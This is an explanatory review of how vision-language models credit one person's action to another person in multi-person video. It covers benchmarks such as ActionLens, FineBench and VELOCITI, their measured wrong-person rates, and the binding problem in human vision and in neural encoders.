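# Agent and action attribution errors in multi-person video understanding

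## What it means to give an action to the wrong person

A vision-language model takes images or video frames together with text, usually a question, and answers in text. When several people are in view, the model can make an attribution error, in which it recognises an action correctly but assigns it to someone other than its agent, the person who performed it.

In a video clip, a man and a woman are at a table. The man picks up a phone and the woman watches him. A user asks a model what the woman is doing. "She is watching the man" is correct. "She is writing" is wrong because nobody in the clip writes anything. "She is picking up a phone" is wrong because it attributes the man's action to the woman. This last error is easy to miss because anyone who checks the answer by looking for someone picking up a phone will find it in the clip.

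Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a similar scene in *ActionLens*. They point out that a human viewer registers without effort who took the phone and that it was not the neighbour. Their test asks multiple-choice questions about one of two people in a clip, and one of the false answers is always true of the other person. They call this wrong-person option a "binding trap". Most of the models they analysed, the newest of which are from 2026, picked it more often than they would have by guessing at random among the false answers.

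### Three errors that look alike

An attribution error occurs when a model recognises an action correctly but assigns it to the wrong person. This differs from misrecognising the action, as when a man puts a phone down and the model labels the movement as picking it up. It also differs from misidentification, which means giving a person the wrong name. For example, a face-recognition system might compare the man's face with a set of photographs and return the name of someone who was never in the room. Errors of this kind have led to several wrongful arrests.

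Attribution and identification can fail independently. A model can name Anna and David correctly and still report that Anna picked up the phone when it was David who did. It can also make this kind of error without naming anyone, for example by attributing a man's action to "the woman on the right". Better face matching would therefore not fix attribution errors, although a correct name makes the resulting false statement more damaging.

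Misrecognition and misattribution are hard to tell apart from a single answer. If a man is picking up a phone and a model reports that the woman is, it may have assigned his action to her, or it may have misread a movement of her own hand. Both count as attribution errors, because the definition depends on the answer, whatever its cause. To learn about causes, researchers have to count many answers and compare the share that name the wrong person with the share expected by chance.

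*CrossHOI-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models recognise what people do with objects, lists two separate weaknesses. The first is identifying only part of what a person is doing, such as mentioning only the jump when someone jumps while holding a surfboard. The second is attributing a nearby person's interaction to the person in question.

### How a model takes in a video

A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300 images, but the model receives only a few of them. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, or ten frames for this clip, and may lose detail in fast action at that rate. A hand closes on a phone in well under a second. If one frame shows the phone on the table between two hands and the next shows it already in the air, the model may not receive any frame that shows who took it.

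A vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into numbers, then cuts each frame into a grid of small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Most systems condense these lists before they reach the language model. In Qwen3-VL, a widely used open model, a small network compresses the lists from every two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, a unit that the language model can process alongside text tokens (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Some merging also happens across time. In the previous version, Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder fuses every two consecutive frames as it forms the patches, according to *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models find moments in video.

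In the set-up of *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), a study of video compression, Qwen3-VL receives two frames per second and turns each pair into one step of at most 196 tokens. The clip at the table becomes ten steps and fewer than 2,000 tokens. If the woman fills a tenth of the picture, only about 20 tokens cover her in each step, and some of those also cover the edge of the table or the man's sleeve. Gemini uses 66 tokens per frame at its low-resolution setting and 258 otherwise. If these were spread evenly over the picture, six or seven would cover her at low resolution and about 26 otherwise.

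Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames and encodes each visual token's position in time, height and width. The language model receives this sequence together with the question. It combines them through attention, the operation by which a token draws information from other tokens, and produces the answer one token at a time.

No stage of this path processes a person as a unit. Each token has a position and a time, but no label for whose body it shows. The woman enters the language model as about 200 tokens spread over ten steps. Learned relations among those tokens determine whether the model treats them as one person and whether it associates the phone with her or with the man. Linking features or actions to the individual they belong to is called binding.

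Training often produces such relations, but the design does not guarantee them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell from an encoder's internal values whether two image patches belong to the same object. Its accuracy was 90.2% for the best encoder but only 76.3% for one with a different training objective, where always answering "different objects" would have scored 72.6%. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal is 12 to 13 points less reliable at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Two people in one frame are objects of the same class. Both studies tested encoders on still images, so they show a weakness in the first stage of a video model but not how much the later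 stages correct it.

Other designs enforce grouping. In Slot Attention, for example, a small set of "slots" compete for the tokens, so that each slot comes to represent one object. Li and colleagues note that this external module makes scaling and training harder. The published architecture of Qwen3-VL has no such module.

The latest change lets the model search the video itself and reload a short stretch at a higher frame rate. Doshi and Lučić announced this mode in September 2026 in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, and they report up to 7% better accuracy on standard video benchmarks and up to 88% fewer tokens. The mode could well recover the moment when the hand closes on the phone, but it does not by itself give the model a unit that stands for a person. The default is still a fixed rate of one frame per second.

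### Five steps to a correct attribution

Suppose the man in the clip then gets up, walks behind the woman and hands her the phone. A correct account of who did what now needs five things.

1. Picking out the person. The user may write a referring expression, a phrase that singles out one individual, such as "the second person from the left", or draw a visual marker (a box, number or outline) on the frames. The typical error is to settle on the neighbour. The model then describes the man accurately in reply to a question about the woman.

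2. Locating the action. Finding the frames and the image region that a sentence describes is called spatiotemporal grounding. The answer is often a tube: a sequence of bounding boxes, each a rectangle marking where the target is in one frame. Researchers score a box by its overlap with the correct one, dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. The typical error here is the wrong moment. At the end of the clip the woman does hold the phone, and a model that relies on those frames may conclude that she picked it up.

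3. Following the person. The boxes that a system assigns to one person over successive frames form a track. When the man passes behind the woman, his track can jump to her. After such an identity switch, everything he does goes into her record.

4. Tying the action to the person. Even with both people located and followed, the model has to connect the pick-up to one of them, and the typical error is the wrong-person answer. *FineBench* (2026), a test of fine-grained human activity, reports that correct attribution gets harder the more people are present. *CrossHOI-Bench* offers a likely reason, that attention across the whole image mixes the features of people who stand close together.

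5. Assigning the roles. A handover has an agent and a recipient, the person to whom the action is done. A model can find both people, the right moment and the right verb, and still report that the woman handed the phone to the man.

A general vision-language model produces one answer rather than running these steps as separate stages. A failure at any of the first four steps can produce the same false sentence, "the woman picked up the phone", so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which step failed. Tests therefore try to remove some of the steps. For example, drawing a box around the person throughout the clip makes the answer depend less on picking out and following that person, so the remaining errors are more likely to come from linking the action to the wrong person.

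### From one label per clip to who did what to whom

For a long time, the standard datasets could not measure attribution errors. KTH, HMDB and UCF101 consisted of short clips that their makers had trimmed by hand to capture a single action (Gu, Sun et al., *AVA*, 2017). A system had to output one label per clip and did not have to identify who performed the action. Later versions that added positions still had sparse coverage. In UCF101's basketball clips, for example, only the dunking player is annotated.

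Work on still images addressed the problem earlier. In *Visual Semantic Role Labeling*, Gupta and Malik (2015) collected labels for 16,000 people in 10,000 photographs, covering 26 actions and the objects involved, and sorted their own systems' mistakes. The most common mistake was a wrong action label. They also found "mis-pairing", in which the system attached an object of the right kind to the wrong person. This was common where several people rode horses or worked on laptops side by side. Their category for wrong labels did not distinguish between crediting a person with an action that nobody performed and crediting them with a neighbour's action.

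The AVA dataset, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2018, labels each person's actions in a video separately. It covers fifteen minutes from each of 430 films and contains 1.58 million action labels. Once per second, every visible person gets a bounding box and labels from a list of 80 actions: one for posture, up to three for interactions with objects and up to three for interactions with other people. Annotators saw one boxed person at a time, and a label counted only if at least two of three annotators confirmed it. The team also linked each person's boxes from second to second. Their system set records on two older datasets but scored only 15.6% on AVA, where 100% would mean finding every action of every person without false alarms. The low score is partly due to small figures and subtle distinctions such as touching versus holding, so it does not measure attribution alone.

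AVA doesn't identify the other person in an interaction, so its label for watching a person records that the woman is watching someone, but not whom. Sadhu, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Semantic Role Labeling for Video Understanding*, included this information in VidSitu, a set of 29,000 ten-second film clips. For every two seconds, annotators chose a verb for the most salient event and filled in its roles: who did it, to whom or what, and often where or how. They described people in free text ("woman with shield") and reused the same phrase whenever the same person appeared again in the clip. This makes it possible to test whether a model identifies a person consistently as their role changes.

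VidSitu sacrifices some coverage to do this. It records only one event every two seconds, so it may omit the woman who merely watches. It identifies people only by phrases because bounding boxes would have cost too much. Neither dataset combines every person's actions and position with the direction of each interaction.

General video models have since replaced systems built for one dataset, and users can ask them anything about anyone in the frame. Popular tests of these models mostly cover the scene as a whole, and Faure and colleagues note that leading models often score above 80% on them. To test attribution, they derived 6,701 questions from AVA's labels for 64 films. Human annotators therefore fixed the answers, but the test is limited to Hollywood footage. They warn that performance gaps may differ in sports broadcasts or surveillance video, where cameras move and people block one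 another from view in different ways.

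## How often models choose the wrong person's action

The actor test in Faure and colleagues' *ActionLens* is the most direct measurement of attribution errors so far. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open (downloadable) model they tested, answers about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and about one in seven of its answers gives the other person's action. Other teams have found the same mistake in tests on other footage, but few count it separately from other mistakes.

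### Two boxes and four options

The test has 2,000 questions, each about a silent five-second film clip. A red box follows one person through the clip and a blue box follows another. Up to five more people may be in the scene. The model has to choose which of four options describes what the person in the blue box is doing. One option is the correct answer, and another, the wrong-person option, is what the person in the red box is doing. The other two are different actions that the person in the blue box is not doing.

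Because of the boxes, the model hardly has to pick out or follow anyone. It also receives 32 frames, about six per second, so it is less likely to miss the decisive moment than it would be at one frame per second.

The answers come from AVA's human labels, but many of the early questions were still flawed. In the first batch, 85.5% of the questions had at least one supposedly false option that was true of the person in blue. In 54%, the correct answer was something like talking or listening, which viewers cannot confirm from a silent clip. People got only 53% of an early pilot of the whole benchmark right. After fourteen rounds of checks and repairs, four people from outside the team answered 250 of the actor questions, with one person per question, and scored 92.4%. The team had already removed questions that viewers could not settle by eye, so people would probably do worse on arbitrary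 footage.

On the same 250 questions, people got 231 right (92.4%) and GPT-5.2 got 190 (76.0%), the best result of any model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.4%, and guessing would give 25%. With a sample of 250, the uncertainty is about five points either way, so GPT-5.2 is clearly worse than people but may not be better than InternVL3.5-38B, an open model that scored 72.8%.

Faure and colleagues report that open models scored between 34.0% (LLaVA-Video-7B) and 67.7% (Qwen3.5-27B) on the full set of 2,000 questions, but their results also include a lower score of 30.7% for Gemma-3-4B.

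They also ran a control, which showed that individual answers are unstable. For four models, they swapped the red and blue boxes and asked about the same person as before, with the same options in the same order. Average accuracy moved by about two points at most, but between 8% and 23% of individual answers changed, depending on the model.

### How many errors name the other person

Faure and colleagues compute the wrong-person rate, the share of a model's errors in which it chose the wrong-person option, because accuracy alone does not show whether a model confused two people. There are three wrong options, so a model that errs at random would have a rate of one third.

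Qwen3.5-27B answered 67.7% of the 2,000 questions correctly and made 646 errors. In 45.0% of those errors, or about 291, it chose the other person's action, which amounts to 14.5% of all its answers. The other 355 errors were split between the two remaining wrong options, about 178 each, so the model chose the other person's action about 1.6 times as often as either of them.

The last column of the table repeats this multiplication for nine of the 16 models in the analysis.

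| Model | Correct answers | Wrong-person rate (share of errors) | Share of all answers that name the other person's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.7% | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 34.0% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.9% | 48.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7% | 45.0% | 14.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.5% | 43.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.0% | 36.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 31.7% | 11.4% |
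| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.4% | 29.4% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 28.1% | 12.0% |

LLaVA-Video-7B is the most striking case, choosing the correct person's action and the other person's action equally often, about 34% of the time each. It chooses each of the two remaining options only about 16% of the time. The model seems able to recognize which actions occur in the clip but almost unable to match them to the right people.

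A model can have a high rate without making many errors of this kind. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest accuracy but also the fourth-highest rate. This makes sense if a better model first learns to rule out actions that nobody performs, because most of its remaining errors would then be choosing the neighbour's action. The last column matters more to someone who relies on the answers. Qwen3.5-27B does slightly worse there than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, although it answers more questions correctly.

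### Is the bias systematic?

Faure and colleagues conclude that models systematically select the wrong person's action. Thirteen of the 16 models have a wrong-person rate above one third, and for most of them the excess is far too large to be noise. Two of the thirteen are borderline. InternVL3.5-4B, at 35.2%, made about 900 errors, so chance alone could move its rate by about three points either way. The same is true of Qwen3.5-4B, at 36.5%. Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B are below one third. All three come from one developer, whose newer Qwen3.5 models are above one third. So most models have this tendency, but something about how a model is built or trained can remove it.

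The one-third baseline also assumes that a model which never mixes people up would spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. This is doubtful, because the other person's action happens in the clip and therefore suits the setting. In a restaurant scene, "eating" is a more plausible wrong answer than "swimming", whoever is eating. A model that guesses from the setting would choose the wrong-person option more than a third of the time without confusing one person with another.

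A small sports pilot gives some support to this worry. The team generated 500 questions of the same form from 120 volleyball videos and ran three models on them. Accuracy was close to what the same models had scored on films, between 48.0% and 57.6%. The wrong-person rate was very different:

| Model | Wrong-person rate on films | Wrong-person rate on volleyball |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.9% | 23.9% |
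| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40.6% | 17.7% |

All three are above chance on films and well below it on volleyball. If the other false options in the pilot were also volleyball actions, as seems likely, the wrong-person option no longer had the advantage of being the only one that suited the scene. But the pilot is weak evidence, because nobody checked its questions by eye and the first unchecked batch of film questions was badly flawed. If many of the volleyball options also happen to be true of the boxed player, some correct choices are being counted as errors, which lowers the wrong-person rate.

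Either way, the pilot limits what we can conclude from the film result. On films, between 11% and 34% of all answers from the 16 models gave the other person's action, which is a high rate of false statements about people, whatever the cause. It is less clear that models choose the action because a neighbour performs it. The same models' wrong-person rate without video would be a better baseline than one third.

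Faure and colleagues ran five models without video to measure how accurate they could be from the wording alone. Gemma-4-31B fell to 23.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but InternVL3.5-38B still got 43.3% and Qwen3.5-9B 41.5%. Both did better than Gemma-3-27B did with the clip. Some actions are much more common in films than others, and a model that has learned this can probably narrow down the options. Adding the clip raised each of the five models' scores by between 14.0 and 39.6 points, so the test does measure vision. But some models score well above 25% without the video, so a score of 45% may reflect very little use of it.

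### Crowds

Most clips outside tests have no coloured boxes, and many have more than two people. *FineBench* covers these conditions with 199,420 questions that identify the person in words. The best open model in that study, Qwen2.5-VL 7B from early 2025, scored 71.7% in scenes with two people and 53.4% in scenes with ten or more. The smallest, InternVL-2.5 1B, dropped from 53.7% to 26.9%, barely better than guessing.

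Part of this fall has causes other than attribution. The phrases that identify people get harder to follow as the crowd grows, from "the person on the left" when one or two people are in view to phrases like "the second person from the left" when there are three or more. The model then has to count, and if it miscounts, it may describe the neighbour accurately and still be wrong. People in a crowd also tend to be smaller in the frame and to block one another from view, which makes their actions harder to recognise even when the model looks at the right person.

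In *ActionLens*'s test on interactions between two people, identifying them by phrases instead of boxes lowered scores by 0.8 to 4.1 points when two people were present and by 8.1 to 13.1 points when four were. Each question needed two phrases, so a single phrase would presumably lower scores less. Harder phrases could still explain a good part of the 18 points that Qwen2.5-VL loses. Rerunning *FineBench* with boxes instead of phrases would show how much.

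The false options in *FineBench* also make the result harder to interpret. They are actions similar to the correct one, such as clapping for waving, rather than the actions of other people in the scene. If a model looks at the wrong person, that person's action is often not among the options, so the model's answer reveals little about what went wrong. Wording also helps models choose correctly. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 43.5% over the whole test without any video, so the video may add only about ten points in the largest crowds.

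*FineBench* and *ActionLens* are not independent findings, because they share a first author and both take their answers from AVA's labels for 64 films. Any oddity in those labels, or in how Hollywood stages scenes with several people, affects both. The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence, since *FineBench* has about 3,100 questions per film. *ActionLens* recalculated its uncertainty by resampling whole films instead of single questions, and its margins of error grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

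### The same error in photographs

Models also make this error on still photographs, where they don't have to find the right moment or track a person over time. *CrossHOI-Bench* uses such photographs, and each question has four options, more than one of which can be correct. A person reviewed every question by hand and added difficult false options, some of which describe what people nearby are doing. In one example, the target player is blocking a ball, but the model identifies the action as throwing.

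Five models attributed a neighbour's action to the target person in 21.6% to 24.6% of their wrong predictions. These figures are not comparable with the wrong-person rates on films, because a neighbour's action is only one of several kinds of false option in the photographs. But because they come from a different team, with different images and labels, they are more useful as confirmation than another test built on AVA would be.

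The team also compared two tasks on the same photographs. In the first, the model had to report what anybody in the picture was doing. In the second, it had to report only what one person, marked with a box, was doing. Precision, the share of chosen options that are correct, was lower in the second task by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and by 9.1 points for InternVL3-8B. Attribution errors would produce such a drop, since a neighbour's action counts as correct only in the first task. But some of the drop is automatic, because the first task has more correct options, so even random choices would be more precise.

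Older systems that specialise in detecting interactions keep better track of where each person is, and according to *CrossHOI-Bench* they confuse neighbouring people less often. They still fail when bodies overlap.

### Agreeing to a false statement

People often ask these models whether something happened, rather than giving them four options to choose from. In *VELOCITI*, Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues tested this by showing models a ten-second film clip with one caption and asking whether the caption fits. Each true caption is paired with a false one, which the model judges separately. The clips and the facts about them come from VidSitu, the dataset that records who did what to whom. A language model turned those records into sentences, and people checked the resulting pairs.

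In one clip, a man in grey trousers spins on one leg near a parking lot. A false caption can credit the spin to "the warrior in brown", who is not in the clip, or to the man in the black hat, who is there but doing something else. A model can reject the first caption just by detecting that there is no warrior, but to reject the second it has to identify which man did the spinning.

The seven tests of this kind differ in what makes the false caption false. The table gives scores for LLaVA-OneVision-72B, the strongest open model in the study, on all the questions, and human scores on a sample of 150 questions per test.

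| Test | What is wrong with the false caption | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent random | The person it names is not in the clip | 63.7% | 91.5% |
| Agent binding | It names another person from the same clip | 45.4% | 92.9% |
| Agent coreference | It says one person did two things that two different people did | 38.6% | 92.6% |
| Action adversarial | The action is plausible but does not occur | 33.1% | 92.9% |
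| Action manner | The action occurs in a different manner, such as angrily instead of gently | 29.3% | 89.9% |
| Action binding | Someone else in the clip performs the action | 45.1% | 91.5% |
| Event chronology | Two events are in the wrong order | 46.5% | 100% |

These scores look low partly because the scoring is strict. A model earns a point only if it answers yes to the true caption and no to the false one. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering yes would score zero. Earlier tests of this type only required the model to assign a higher probability to the true caption than to the false one. By that easier standard, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scores 83.3% on agent binding instead of 45.4%.

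An example from the supplement to *VELOCITI* shows where the difference comes from. A man in a red flannel shirt coughs inside a car. The model assigns a probability of 0.91 to the caption describing this and 0.5 to "the man in the green flannel shirt is coughing." It would pass under the older standard because it ranks the correct caption higher. But a probability of 0.5 doesn't rule out the claim about the man in green, and the ranking would be no use to someone who asked only about him.

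The supplement also breaks each strict score into the share of true captions the model accepts and, for those it accepts, the share of paired false captions it rejects. When the false caption names someone absent from the clip, LLaVA-OneVision-72B accepts 81.6% of the true captions and rejects 78.1% of the false ones. When the false caption names another person in the clip, the rates are 79.5% and 57.1%. The strict score therefore drops from 63.7% to 45.4% almost entirely because the model accepts more false captions about the wrong person. In the coreference test, where captions call the acting person only "the person" and the model must identify that the same person did two things, it rejects 44.4% of the false captions.

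Every model that scored above zero was worse at rejecting captions that named another person from the same clip than captions that named an absent person. For actions, LLaVA-OneVision-72B was better at rejecting one that someone else in the clip performs (45.1%) than a plausible one that nobody performs (33.1%), and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. Captions were therefore harder to reject when the wrong person came from the same clip, but this was not generally true of wrong actions.

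Some models accept most captions, whether true or false. In the agent binding test, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 93.9% of the true captions but also about three-quarters of the false ones. If such a model answers "yes" to "did the man in the black hat do it?", that is weak evidence that he did. GPT-4o rejected more captions of both kinds. It accepted only 64.0% of the true captions but rejected 69.8% of their false counterparts.

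All of these are models from 2024, and the scores shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones.

### What multiple choice adds and hides

Saravanan and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions because they found that the order of the options sways models. They showed models both captions, asked for the better one, and then repeated the question with the order reversed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B mostly answered B, so over all seven tests it was right 96.5% of the time when the true caption was option B and 28.7% of the time when it was option A. GPT-4o was right 83.9% of the time when the true caption was option A and 74.8% when it was option B. The effect nearly vanished on very easy questions, so models seem to fall back on position when they are unsure.

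*ActionLens* and *FineBench* are both multiple choice, so a model's preference for certain answer positions may affect their results, but it probably does not explain the high wrong-person rates. *ActionLens* spreads its correct answers almost evenly over the four positions. If the wrong-person option is spread evenly too, a model that favours option B will pick the other person's action no more often than any other wrong answer. This preference would then pull the wrong-person rate towards one third of errors and make the confusion look smaller than it is.

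The right answer is harder to guess from the wording alone in *VELOCITI* than in the film questions of *ActionLens*. Without video, the strict score of LLaVA-OneVision-72B on agent binding fell from 45.4% to 6.7%. The 6.7% is a little misleading, because a model without the clip tends to give both captions the same answer and so scores below random guessing. A fairer check is a text-only program that picks the more plausible of the two captions. It was right 53.4% of the time on agent binding, where chance is 50%, and 63.7% of the time on the coreference test, so some false captions in that test sound odd even without the video.

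### Other footage and newer models

Three later studies use sources other than films labelled for AVA or VidSitu. *MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses a television series and creates some of its false options by swapping people and actions within one clip. InternVL2.5-78B scored 90.1% on the basic questions and 73.4% on the advanced ones, and GPT-4o scored 83.8% and 58.7%. The advanced questions also cover fine details of people's appearance, so the drop does not measure attribution alone. It is still consistent with models recognising the contents of a scene well but doing worse when they have to match several actions to several people.

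*A³Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,683 short clips of real violence from social media and two existing collections of crime and fight videos. Models must identify the aggressive act, the aggressor, the victim, or all three. The false options include other people visible in the clip and versions of the event with the aggressor and victim swapped. All 17 models scored below 50%, and they did worst when they had to identify the act, aggressor and victim in one answer.

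*A³Bench* found that models often mistook victims and bystanders for aggressors and tended to pick whoever stood out most in the picture. A wrong-person rate doesn't show this pattern because it measures only how often a model picks the wrong person, not which kind of person. The footage is hard, but people can mostly interpret it. When one annotator rechecked another's work, they disagreed about who was the aggressor and who was the victim in fewer than 5% of cases.

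*VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tests the newest models with 1,000 four-option questions about fast action such as fights, team sports and dance, where the decisive evidence typically lasts less than a second. Some of the false options swap the people involved. Gemini 4 Argon answered 80.8% correctly after one pass over the video at one frame per second, and 88.1% when it could go back and inspect parts of it more closely. Qwen3.8-Flash went from 63.5% to 76.2%.

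These results are good evidence that models have improved a lot at reading fast action since GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence about attribution, because only 75 of the 1,000 questions are mainly about which person acts and another 165 are about who acts on whom. The total scores therefore mostly reflect other skills. Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions, after processing the clips at 24 frames per second. People reviewed them, but the model may still do better on questions that match how it interprets a clip than on questions from another source.

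Qwen3.8-Flash answered 20 more of those 75 questions correctly when it could inspect the video again. This gain of 26.7 points was larger than its gain on any other type of question. At least for this model, many errors about who acted therefore came from not having seen enough, rather than from an inability to link an action to a person it had seen clearly. The same may hold for other models on fast footage, but it is a less likely explanation for errors on the film clips in *ActionLens*, where models already received about six frames per second.

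### Model size

*ActionLens* found that InternVL3.5-38B was no better than Qwen3.5-4B at telling two people apart, though it has nearly ten times as many parameters (the values that training adjusts), 38 billion compared with 4 billion. On the actor test, the larger model scored 65.5% and the smaller one 66.0%. Across all question types, both scored 63.6%.

The effect of model size varies by family. On the actor test, InternVL3.5 rose from 54.8% at 4B to 65.5% at 38B, and LLaVA-Video rose from 34.0% at 7B to 45.0% at 32B. The three Qwen3.5 models scored 66.0% at 4B, 64.6% at 9B and 67.7% at 27B, differences small enough to be noise. Their wrong-person rate rose with size, from 36.5% to 37.9% to 45.0%.

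Other tests also show mixed effects of model size. In *VELOCITI*, the larger LLaVA-OneVision scored 38.6% at recognising the same person across two events, against 8.0% for the smaller one. When the false caption named another person from the clip, the larger model scored 45.4% and the smaller 32.9%. In *CrossHOI-Bench*, the two smaller models gave a neighbour's action in 21.6% and 24.6% of their wrong predictions, and the three larger models fell between those figures. Baker and colleagues found that larger models brought only limited gains on violent footage.

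Something other than size must explain the large gaps between families, and training is the obvious candidate. The developers of Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 report how well their models locate objects from a description, which suggests they worked on this ability. LLaVA-Video's published training data consist of captions and questions, with no mention of bounding boxes. In this evaluation the model also averaged neighbouring image tokens, which could blur two people standing close together. Faure and colleagues don't claim to know which of these matters, because the better-scoring families are also the newer ones. A newer generation can make a large difference even within one family. The small Gemma-4-E4B, from 2026, beats the previous generation's 27B model by ten points on the actor test.

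## How models tie features to one individual, and why the tie fails

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A system that only detects red, blue, squares and circles therefore produces the same output for both. To tell them apart, it also has to represent which colour belongs to which shape. The binding problem is the question of how a brain or a neural network does this. The same problem arises in the scene at the table, where a model has to represent which person is picking up a phone and which is watching.

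Psychologists worked on this problem long before vision-language models existed. Anne Treisman's feature-integration theory, from 1980, holds that human vision registers colours, shapes and movement across the whole scene at once, but joins them into objects only where a person is attending, one location after another. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) point out in *The eye that binds* that, on this theory, features in the rest of the scene are still unbound and can change places. Much of the evidence comes from search tasks, as *Attention and binding in visual working memory* recounts. People quickly find a blue square among red squares, but are much slower when the display also contains blue triangles, because then neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target.

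When people can't attend to every object, they sometimes combine features from two different ones. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed observers three coloured letters with black digits on either side, and asked them to name the digits first and then describe the letters. The observers often reported the colour of one letter with the identity of another, an error known as an illusory conjunction. *Demystifying visual awareness* instead attributes the errors to a double task that was too complex and a display time that the researchers had tuned until people made errors without merely guessing.

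Psychologists have also disputed whether attention is what binds an object's features together. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* re-examined a study that had suggested it is not. People who reported the identity of a wrong item also tended to report that item's colour, so they had often perceived the wrong item whole instead of mixing features from two items. Video models can make both kinds of error, either describing the wrong person correctly or combining one person's coat with another person's action.

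People make this kind of error with more than letters. They misbind colour and direction of motion, according to *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* cites studies in which people misremember who performed which action, an error older adults make more often than younger ones.

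### Shared codes and separate codes

How a system encodes two objects determines whether they interfere with each other. A conjunctive code has a separate entry for every combination, so "red square" and "red circle" have nothing in common. A compositional code uses the same code for red in both. With eight colours and eight shapes, a conjunctive code needs 64 entries and a compositional one needs 16. A compositional code also generalises, because anything the system learns about red things applies to a red triangle it has never encountered. But when a red square and a blue circle are both in view, all four codes are active, and they don't indicate which colour goes with which shape.

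A purely conjunctive code is unworkable for scenes with people, because it would need one entry for a woman in a green coat picking up a phone, another for the same woman putting it down, and another for every other combination of person and action. Any system flexible enough to describe arbitrary footage will therefore have some interference unless it tracks which features go together.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses a compositional or a conjunctive code. They showed it pictures of single coloured letters, using four colours and four letters, averaged its internal values for each combination over 81 positions, and measured how similar the averages were. In a compositional code, a red L should be partly similar to a red T, while in a conjunctive code it should be as different from a red T as from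 a blue T. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern.

In both patterns every combination is most similar to itself, so a purely compositional code would also score about 0.63 against the conjunctive pattern, if sharing one feature counts as half similarity. The 0.63 therefore doesn't show that the code is partly conjunctive. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same tendency (0.83 against 0.56), as did Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46), although neither pattern describes Gemma very well.

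### Why the number of objects is not enough

If shared codes cause the errors, models should do worse when objects have features in common. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* by asking GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to list every object in pictures of 10 to 15 two-dimensional shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones.

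Errors rose with the number of feature triplets in a picture, for both flat and solid shapes. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form one, because two objects are green and two are triangles. Given these objects, the model may report a yellow X, which isn't there. Similarly, if a video shows a standing woman, a seated woman and a seated man, the model could report a standing man.

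Errors also rose with the number of objects, so this result alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations. The search task separates them better. When the target was a green circle among red ones, all four models were right every time, even with 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. A model that could not handle many objects would have failed on the circles too.

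In counting tasks, models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. The errors on identical objects suggest that the models also have trouble keeping similar individuals apart, which should matter when people wear uniforms. These errors are not illusory conjunctions, because identical objects have no differing colours to swap.

The team also compared one picture of three pairs of shapes with three separate pictures of one pair each. GPT-4V named all the features correctly in 85% of the combined pictures and 100% of the separate ones. The model could evidently recognise the shapes, but was less reliable when they appeared together. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effects may be different in current ones.

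Haputhanthri and colleagues found a likely mechanism in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the model pictures of 50 objects: one target and three roughly equal groups of distractors that shared its colour, its shape or neither. The model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. By the same mechanism, a model asked about a woman in a red coat could draw in information from other women and other red coats.

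### What the vision encoder passes on

The ties between features could already be missing from the encoder's output, in which case nothing in the language model could restore them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, set out to measure how much survives. Let O be a list that records, for every possible object, whether it is in the picture, and let Z be the encoder's internal values. They define binding information as

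I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone consults Z, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. H(O) is then one bit. An encoder that outputs only "red, blue, square, circle" leaves the whole bit unresolved, so its binding information is zero.

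Nobody can compute H(O | Z) directly for a real encoder, so the team trained small networks, called probes, to predict the objects from Z and used their prediction loss as an estimate. An imperfect probe overstates the remaining uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate how much information Z contains about the objects.

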